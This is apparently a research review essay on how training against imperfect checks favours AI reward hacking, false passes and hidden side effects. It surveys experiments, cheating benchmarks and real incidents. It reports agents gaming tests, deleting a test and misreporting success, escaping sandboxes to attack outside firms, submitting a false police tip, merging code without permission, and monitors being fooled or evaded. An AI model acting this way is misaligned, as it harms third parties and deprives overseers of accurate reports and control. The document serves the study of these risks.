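In their experiments, Moya, Thornley and Lin studied only false passes, using a check that accepted all correct choices and some wrong ones. In their theory, part of the push towards wrong answers grows with the share of answers that are already wrong, so the starting point should matter a great deal. They tested this by training from three starting points in a contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which the system sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward.

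| Wrong share of accepted choices at the start | Correct choices during training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | became more common |
| 0.3 | became more common, then less |
| 0.5 | became less common throughout |

The reward rose in all three runs. Someone who saw only the reward could not have distinguished the first run, where training worked, from the third, where it did steady damage. The second run could mislead a developer who tests early, because an audit during the first phase would have found real improvement.

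The effect was larger in the language-model experiment. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier part was wrong, so a model could pass by copying the hint. Moya and colleagues first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that fail the check. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model passed the check on 99.4% of test prompts and gave the correct answer on 2.2%.

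The mixture contained as many copied hints as correct answers, as in the worst of the three bandit runs, and produced the same kind of outcome. The audit correction described earlier raised correctness to 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and to 95.2% with audits of one in four. In a neural-network version of the bandit, a more general remedy that penalizes large gradients did not stop wrong choices from becoming more common.

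This result probably differs from Zhang's, where the wrong share stayed flat for 400 steps, because the wrong answers were of a different kind. Copying a hint is a simple rule that passes the check on every prompt, so a model that adopts it succeeds more often. Zhang's wrong programs were real attempts at the problem that happened to pass the check, and they contained no general trick for the model to learn. Moya and colleagues designed their task to include an easy trick, so their experiment demonstrates the mechanism well but doesn't show how common it is.

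Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks" in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They mean that a reward compresses everything people want into one number, and that strong optimization will exploit what that number leaves out. "Inevitable" is too strong, given the evidence from Zhang and from the bandit that started at 0.1. Pressure made things worse where the flaw in the check offered an easier way to pass and the system already used it often enough.

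### Does training teach a model to follow its grader?

Each trick described so far was specific to one task. A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. A model with this habit would have no built-in tendency to take account of anything unmeasured, in any task.

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer, so the habit of following the grader is hard to detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of the same model, each on about 9,000 invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all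 costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the difference in their behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the developer.

The belief has to come from training because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may recognize a test and behave accordingly. The documents have to set the grader's preference against the users' because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, training one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

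They then applied it to checkpoints, or versions of the model saved during training, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. This run aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

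| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second set of tests used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law as training went on. This trend varied considerably in strength between evaluations. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

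Of the experiments here, the one with the promise comes closest to showing that *side effects* respond to pressure. The broken promise is a side effect of completing the task, and the check for completion doesn't detect it. But the table shows how much the model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, and that dependence can grow without the model being dishonest more often. At the late checkpoint, the model broke its promise about as often after reading documents about a grader that rewards completion as it did before reading any documents. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The choice was also often not hidden, because the model stated it outright in its written reasoning.

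Some evidence points to a less visible trend. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently when they were easy to cheat in. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation was helping it earn reward.

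*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the main result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it does mean that this kind of training doesn't reliably make a model aim to satisfy its grader.

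The difference might lie in how varied the training is. A trick that works in one environment earns rewards only there, whereas guessing what the grader wants can earn them almost everywhere. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to show that more diverse training therefore makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even reward-seeking that is very rare at first dominates by the end of training if the training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at first, the more diversity is needed.

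Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to study questions like this. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on real training pipelines and models. If diversity matters as much as it does in the toy model, the amount of training is a poor measure of selection pressure, because two runs of the same length can put quite different pressure on the same trait.

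### When the pressure includes a detector

By the same argument, if developers add inspection to the reward, training should favour failures that the inspection misses. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalizing visible signs of cheating can leave a model that cheats without showing them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Both groups studied failures that get past a detector, so their results are more relevant to hidden failures than a falling gold score is, but neither group counted the side effects of successful plans.

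However, removing visible cheating can also remove some hidden cheating. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let a model learn from the cheating that a monitor detects, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the deletion could also remove cheating that the monitor missed, apparently because the model had learned both kinds partly as one skill. The earlier calculation, in which hidden side effects spread as inspection removed the visible ones, assumed that a system learns about each kind separately. That assumption did not hold in these experiments, which worked in the developer's favour.

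### What if the model wants to help?

The argument treats an AI system as a supply of plans that compete for a score. Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) objects to a similar picture. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and that a trained system need not want reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats an example credited to Turner, in which a robot has a pattern that amounts to "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Rewards for tidying strengthen this pattern, although it contains nothing about reward.

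In the example of the company's servers, the objection is that training may have given the agent an aim like keeping the service healthy. Such an agent would leave the backups alone even though nobody checks them, because deleting them conflicts with that aim. This is a reason to expect Wang and Huang's λ, the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, to be below 1. It also suggests that leaving something out of the check doesn't by itself make a model indifferent to it.

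*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers agents that weigh a task against a second objective and learn in a sandbox where only the task action gets copied. Selection then favours always putting the task first, "whatever objectives the agent was built with", because selection acts on what an agent does, not on why. An agent that adapts to the sandbox will therefore drift towards ignoring the second objective.

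I would put the disagreement down to the third premise.

If the careful plan and the damaging one score equally well, selection favours neither, and the choice depends on the model's aims. If the damage raises the score, selection works against those aims, and how long they last depends on how strong they are.

Good aims can delay the spread of plans with hidden side effects. In the earlier training example, these plans started at 1% and became as common as clean ones in about three rounds. If the model's aims made them 10,000 times rarer, this would take about nine rounds by the same calculation. The delay could be longer in practice, because the calculation assumes that even the rarest plan gets its share of the reward. With 100,000 plans per round, a one-in-a-million plan would come up about once in ten rounds, and it would then have to pass the check. The chance that training rewards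 one in those ten rounds is about 5%. Aims that make damage very rare can therefore protect a system if training is finite and the aims don't erode for other reasons.

The model's state before reinforcement learning therefore matters, as the bandit's three starting points also suggest. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores the same idea under the name "rich-get-richer". A model's existing tendencies shape what training amplifies, which helps if the model starts out careful and does harm if it already tends to take shortcuts.

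Experiments support both sides. In favour of the objection, OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved a model's results on several alignment benchmarks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 training steps. The model improved in subject areas outside its training and was more robust to prompts that gave it a hostile persona. The effects on two other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or newer models have less room to improve.

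By contrast, the o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader as training continued, and training a model to cheat had a larger effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark and colleagues add that more training examples may not stop a model from guessing what the grader wants, because a model that guesses correctly earns full reward and so isn't corrected. For the same reason, training wouldn't correct a model that sincerely wants to help, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. One model may even do both, trying to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and thinking about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

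None of these studies quite tests the objection. The training on beneficial traits rewarded those traits, so they were measured, and the o3 run had no safety training that might have given the model aims worth defending. A more direct experiment would train a model to be careful, then reward it on tasks where care lowers the score, and count side effects as training continues.

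## What do current AI agents do to pass checks?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much optimization pressure shaped the agents people used in 2025 and 2026. Reports about these agents therefore test the growth claim less directly than an experiment can, but they cover far more capable systems and more realistic tasks. Most of these reports count "cheating" or "reward hacking", terms researchers often use for both side effects and false passes.

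### Tasks with a planted shortcut

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published cases of models gaming realistic software engineering tasks, most of them involving OpenAI's o3. Such cases are found only if a person or another model reads the record of a run and recognizes the trick. Researchers later planted known tricks in tasks to count how often agents used them.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing the wrong thing. In the data-entry task, an agent has to answer questions about text stored in files, but one of the files is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only whether every question has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarize was missing, read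 the grading program, and invented a summary. In the sales task, the agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In the two programming tasks, one of the tests expects a wrong result, so no correct program can pass them all, but the agent is allowed to stop without submitting anything. In two multiple-choice tasks, the model is told that a wrong or harmful option will score well.

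In the other two tasks, the failure is harder to detect. A customer service agent must send every customer a link to rate the conversation. An agent that wants good ratings can deliberately leave out the link when a customer is angry, and someone reading only that conversation couldn't distinguish this from an ordinary slip. The researchers gave each model both friendly and hostile customers and compared how often it left out the link. If an agent omits the link for 40% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its score is the difference, 30%. Similarly, they measured how much more often an email assistant hid a colleague's recommendation of a rival email assistant than a recommendation of a new Slack assistant.

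Every model gamed most of the eight tasks at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed the tasks more at the higher level, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. In several of the tasks, an honest agent has to fail the check. The results therefore show what agents do when passing a check requires doing something wrong, and a company would also need to know how often that is true of its own checks.

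*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could either play honestly or cheat. The agents play text games such as Wordle and can browse a small set of files, where the researchers have planted ways to cheat. A program records when an agent uses one. Twelve models played 21 games, with five sessions of three games each. The table gives the share of sessions in which a model used the planted method at least once.

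| Planted method | Average of 12 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden file that contains the solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Insert text into what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

Averaged over the four methods, the rates range from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model uses one method is a poor guide to how often it uses the others. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of sessions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug least often and inserted text far more often than any other model. A session counts whether or not the agent won, and opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent doesn't use it, so these are not quite rates of false passes.

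Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of three games, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. In the earlier calculation about security controls, a harder task raised the share of bad plans among the accepted ones, even though the agent proposed bad plans no more often. In these games the agents also tried to cheat more often, so the share would rise for both reasons.

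In sessions of ten Wordle games, models often needed several games to find the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. This might just be because they no longer had to search for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence that cheating is habit-forming, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem where agents could see no earlier work: 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A company that runs many agents together could therefore see much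 more cheating than tests of single agents suggest.

### The best models cheat rarely

The security company Gray Swan publishes rates for newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results from December 2026:

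| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of neighbouring models means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for sampling error to explain.

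The low rates count against the strong claim that heavy selection on checks inevitably produces cheating. The most capable models presumably went through a great deal of this selection, yet they are among those that cheat least, and the rate for Claude Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating in its own tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. This agrees with the objection that good aims can withstand selection pressure.

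A less comforting explanation is that developers have trained away only the kinds of cheating that testers look for. Keeping the scenarios private stops a model from memorizing them, but not from recognizing that it is in a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes remark on being evaluated. The tracker alone can't show which explanation is right. But even if the less comforting one is, the models would have to recognize a large variety of unfamiliar scenarios to reach a rate below 1%, so real improvement seems the simpler explanation for at least part of the decline.

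Gray Swan designs its scenarios to tempt the agent, so its rates should be higher than those in everyday work. If one everyday task in 50 offered a comparable temptation, 100,000 tasks would include 2,000 such cases. An agent that gives in to 0.8% of them would cheat 16 times, and one that gives in to 62.8% would cheat 1,256 times. Whether 16 is acceptable depends on how much damage each case does.

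### Cheating when the task is hard

AISI's figures come from cybersecurity tests in which a model must hack through a simulated network, within set limits, to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI counts a run as an attempt to cheat if the model breaks a rule or leaves the permitted area, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model made 475 runs, and the rates of attempted cheating included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Many of these attempts may have failed.

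In one test, a configuration error by AISI left the task with no solution. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. This is the extreme case of a difficult check, because only a dishonest plan could have passed.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, at least 16% of apparently successful runs involved cheating, such as hacking the evaluation. METR also collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests, and rated each one for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach means knowingly going beyond what the user allowed, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment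 or taking resources meant for something else.

METR found that agents "routinely" overreached or deceived on hard tasks, to complete them or to appear to have completed them. Side effects (overreach that completes the task) and false passes (deception about a failed task) therefore both seem to become more common as tasks get harder. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The observed misconduct served the task at hand, as one would expect if it came from selection on task success.

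### Successful work with side effects

One of Gray Swan's scenarios closely resembles the deletion of the backups. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams shared. As Faisal describes it, the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The damage itself freed the space, as the third premise requires. The agent would have got full marks on a check that measured only free space. Gray Swan could count the deletion as cheating because its scenario included the other team's need for the file.

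Side effects have also reached people outside the companies that ran the agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company sorts the actions into four categories:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
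- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In every category except the form, Claude gained something that could help with a task, such as a page or data it couldn't otherwise get, which fits the third premise well. Submitting a form that it should never have sent brought no obvious advantage, and may have been a mistake about what the task required.

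The best-known case involved such a form. According to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a police website on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. The company told the police on 7 October (*Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, CBS News, 2026), 81 days after the tip. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but for most of that time Anthropic could not have warned the police because it did not know about the tip.

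More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests, where models ran without the safeguards of the released versions. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a flag in a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. Because this false information was partly to blame, those four cases are weaker evidence that Claude would knowingly harm outsiders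 to complete a task.

Agents trying to fake a pass can also harm others. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, an uninvolved company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. They were trying to get a better score without doing the work. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

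Such behaviour is rarer in ordinary use than these incidents might suggest. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, including some from her own organization, Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. Some agents merged their changes into the main version of a program without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved the changes. Even if the merged code was good, the side effect was that people lost a chance to inspect it.

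### Code that passes its tests

A functional test checks whether a program produces the expected result, but not whether an attacker could misuse the program or whether another programmer could safely change it later. Suppose an agent writes a customer search that inserts whatever the user types directly into a database command. The search will pass every test that uses ordinary names, but someone who types a fragment of database code could read or delete the records.

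Leaving out the protection doesn't usually help a program pass, so the third premise fails here. Selection on tests alone should therefore not make the flaw more common. Selection would favour the flaw if adding the protection took effort the agent could otherwise spend on passing more tests, or if the protection made some legitimate test fail.

Harm to maintainability can be more directly connected with passing, when the same change weakens the code and produces the apparent success. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' programming tasks, the only way to satisfy the incorrect test is to write a program that gives a wrong result for the tested input, typically by treating it as a special case. Selena Zhang describes an agent that had to convert a set of integration tests, which check whether the parts of a program work together. It could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test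 and reported that the tests had been converted. This was a false pass, and it also left the program with one fewer check for future mistakes.

### How many cases go undetected?

We know about the incidents above only because somebody found them. An investigator's reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases caught, and that share is usually unknown. A reported rate of 4% could mean a true rate of 5% with 80% of cases caught, or a true rate of 20% with 20% caught. A change in the share caught can also hide a trend. If cheating doubled from 10% to 20% of runs while the share caught fell from 80% to 40%, the reported rate would stay at 8%. AISI's finding that attempted cheating doesn't rise with capability has this weakness, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. It warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, but its data give no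 direct evidence for this prediction.

The amount of cheating an audit finds can depend heavily on the effort put into it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks and audited each of the 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes were false. An earlier, similar study had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, and the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of all runs on the Cybench benchmark. Kouremetis describes the true rate as ten times worse than these estimates. Part of the gap must have other causes, because the studies used different models and NIST's figure includes failed runs. NIST also cautions that its figures cover only what its tool detected in older data, and that the tool may have missed cases.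 A fairer comparison would apply both kinds of audit to the same records.

Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents comes close to such a comparison. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, only because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. The model had not concealed anything. Anthropic found that set in August, while preparing records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This wider scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

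That result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. If the wider scan caught only half of all such incidents, it would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, so finding those four doesn't show that the scan has a high catch rate. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the scan. Finding no further cases is therefore good evidence about similar intrusions, but much weaker evidence about damage that nobody has thought to search for.

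A company can use planted failures to measure its monitor's catch rate. Suppose it knows of 100 runs in which agents used a planted shortcut, and its usual monitor flags 60 of them. If the monitor also flags 12 cases in real work, the company can estimate that about 20 occurred. Roth and colleagues' games would suit this because they record every use of a planted method without relying on a judgement about the transcript. But the estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones, and designers can only plant what they have thought of. AISI's method has a related limit. AISI estimated how many cases its monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already identified, so the estimate would leave out any kind of cheating that both people and the monitor miss.

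Asking agents whether they cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have sincerely misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Even so, METR judged that monitoring this reasoning is likely to work for hard tasks, because the most advanced models need written reasoning to solve them. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also have read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once. METR also concluded that agents could not have hidden a large group of unauthorized copies of themselves from an active investigation. Very large failures are therefore probably hard to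 hide from people looking for them, but small ones in routine work may go unnoticed.

Collections of public complaints have the strongest bias towards visible damage. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has gathered 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. Of these, the site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 622 involving destructive actions and only 45 involving tampering with tests. Agents may destroy things more often than they tamper with tests, but a missing database is also obvious, whereas a weakened test may never be noticed. The collection is useful for learning what kinds of damage occur, but it contains almost no information about how common hidden damage is relative to visible damage.

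Scoring works better when it is done by someone other than the agent or its usual check, provided that the scorer measures the right thing. The lists of authorized changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* are one example. The comparison of friendly and hostile customers is another, and it can expose a pattern without identifying any particular dishonest omission. In its own assessment, however, METR gave little weight to artificial tests like these and relied more on real incidents. Researchers can count every failure of the kinds an artificial test includes, but an agent may behave differently in real work. Real incidents avoid that problem but include only what people noticed.

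## Does forbidding each bad plan as it is found help?

Once a company discovers that its agent deletes backups, it can forbid this by subtracting points from any plan that deletes a backup or by putting the ban in the agent's instructions. But the agent still has to lower the bill, so it will look for the best plan that the ban allows. For example, it could leave the existing backups alone and set the storage system to keep new ones for only an hour. This saves nearly as much money and leaves the company almost as exposed to data loss.

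### The nearest unblocked strategy

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes how forbidding bad plans one at a time can become a cycle. An AI system chooses the plan it ranks highest for its goal. People see that the plan is bad and add a penalty that excludes it, and the system's best remaining plan looks acceptable. Then the system becomes more capable and can consider more plans. The plan it now ranks highest closely resembles the forbidden one but differs just enough to escape the penalty, so people have to add another.

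Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the garbage. As it becomes smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It turns to cocaine, and once they have penalized every known drug, it considers inventing a new one. They ban forcing drugs on people, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for the programmers to edit its goal.

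The argument has three preconditions:

- *The system searches for results.* If it values a plan for what the plan leads to, a similar plan will often lead to the same thing.
- *The domain is too rich to enumerate.* People can't check every plan that resembles the forbidden one.
- *The system has no exact specification of what people value.* With one, it could exclude the bad plans itself.

In noughts and crosses, the second precondition fails and a ban on the centre square works. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so anyone can check that no other square is as useful. Chess has far too many positions to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need an endless list of bad moves. Yudkowsky also describes a poor chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board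 for some odd reason. If its programmers forbid this, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

For an agent that manages servers, the second precondition clearly holds, because there are many ways to lose data. The other two depend on the model. A model that already cares about keeping data safe may not look for a substitute, and a language model knows a lot about what people value, though its knowledge is inexact.

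### Bans and detectability

The programmers in Yudkowsky's story see each bad plan before the AI carries it out. In practice, people ban only what they notice and recognize as bad, so the harmful plans that remain are mostly kinds they don't recognize. Whether banning plans makes things worse depends on how often the agent finds a substitute.

Suppose an agent gives up the ability to restore data in 100 runs. In 80 of them it uses methods that inspectors catch 90% of the time, and in the other 20 it uses methods that they catch 5% of the time. Inspectors stop 73 of these plans, and 27 go unnoticed. The company then bans all the methods that inspectors usually catch.

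| What the agent does in the 80 blocked runs | Harmful plans | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| (No bans) | 100 | 27 |
| Always chooses a clean plan | 20 | 19 |
| Chooses a hidden method one time in ten | 28 | 27 |
| Chooses a hidden method half the time | 60 | 57 |
| Always chooses a hidden method | 100 | 95 |

The bans reduce the total number of harmful plans in all but the last case. But if the agent switches to a hidden method in more than about one in ten blocked runs, more harm goes unnoticed than before the bans.

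A perfect maximizer would always replace a banned plan with another hidden method that still raised its score, but a limited search may not find one. Suppose the banned plan comes up once in 100 attempts and its nearest substitute once in 10,000, and either would outscore every clean plan. Without the ban, choosing the best of 100 attempts selects the banned plan 63% of the time. With the ban, it selects the substitute only 1% of the time, but with 10,000 attempts that chance rises to 63%. A ban can therefore work well at the optimization pressure the company tested and fail at higher pressure.

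### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's entry that people were unlikely ever to build a system that maximizes a goal minus improvised penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". He argued that if nobody can define the goal explicitly, the system must not maximize an explicitly defined goal. He took the problem as an argument against that kind of design, and expected most reasonable researchers to be exploring others, which might work or might fail for subtler reasons.

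Yudkowsky suggested that his real disagreement with Christiano was about whether advanced AI systems will maximize *anything* over a rich set of options. Christiano had proposed "approval agents", which choose the action that their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky expected that a more detailed design would show that these agents maximize something too.

Later practice gives each of them some support. Developers train language models largely on human examples and judgements, and the models don't calculate the best of all possible plans. But developers do penalise particular tricks during reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of the model's proposals.

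### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state the argument mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. The utility company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also changes the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

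If the company forbade changes to the thresholds and the simulator, the agent might instead average the sensor readings over a longer period so that fewer cross a threshold. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually rule out any particular failure once they have identified it. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

In the model, the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. True values lie between −1 and 1. Two benchmarks determine what counts as a catastrophe:

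- The *contemporary value* is the most that a designer can expect from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the most that the designer can expect when a capable agent maximizes a goal chosen without that information. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary goal, so Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero.

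Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between the two benchmarks. By Theorem 1, an agent that stays at or above the threshold needs a proxy with at least this much information about the designer's true preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses whose chances of heads are V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximizes the uninformed goal.

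The term p is the highest *attainability* of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that an agent will bring it about if the agent knows the environment and aims for exactly that outcome. Attainability matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a thousand, the designer has to identify about a thousand safe outcomes before one is likely to be available.

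With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the highest attainability is one in a billion, the designer has to convey at least 4 billion bits. That is 500 megabytes, roughly the text of 500 long novels, which is far too much for a list of rules but not for a training set. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, which they treat as a complete record of the agent's future observations. Since D grows only with the logarithm of 1/(V̄ + σ̄/2), their figure requires safe outcomes to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of a trillion. This might be true of raw records, because nearly all possible strings of log entries are meaningless, but a designer would hardly need to exclude those strings one at a time.

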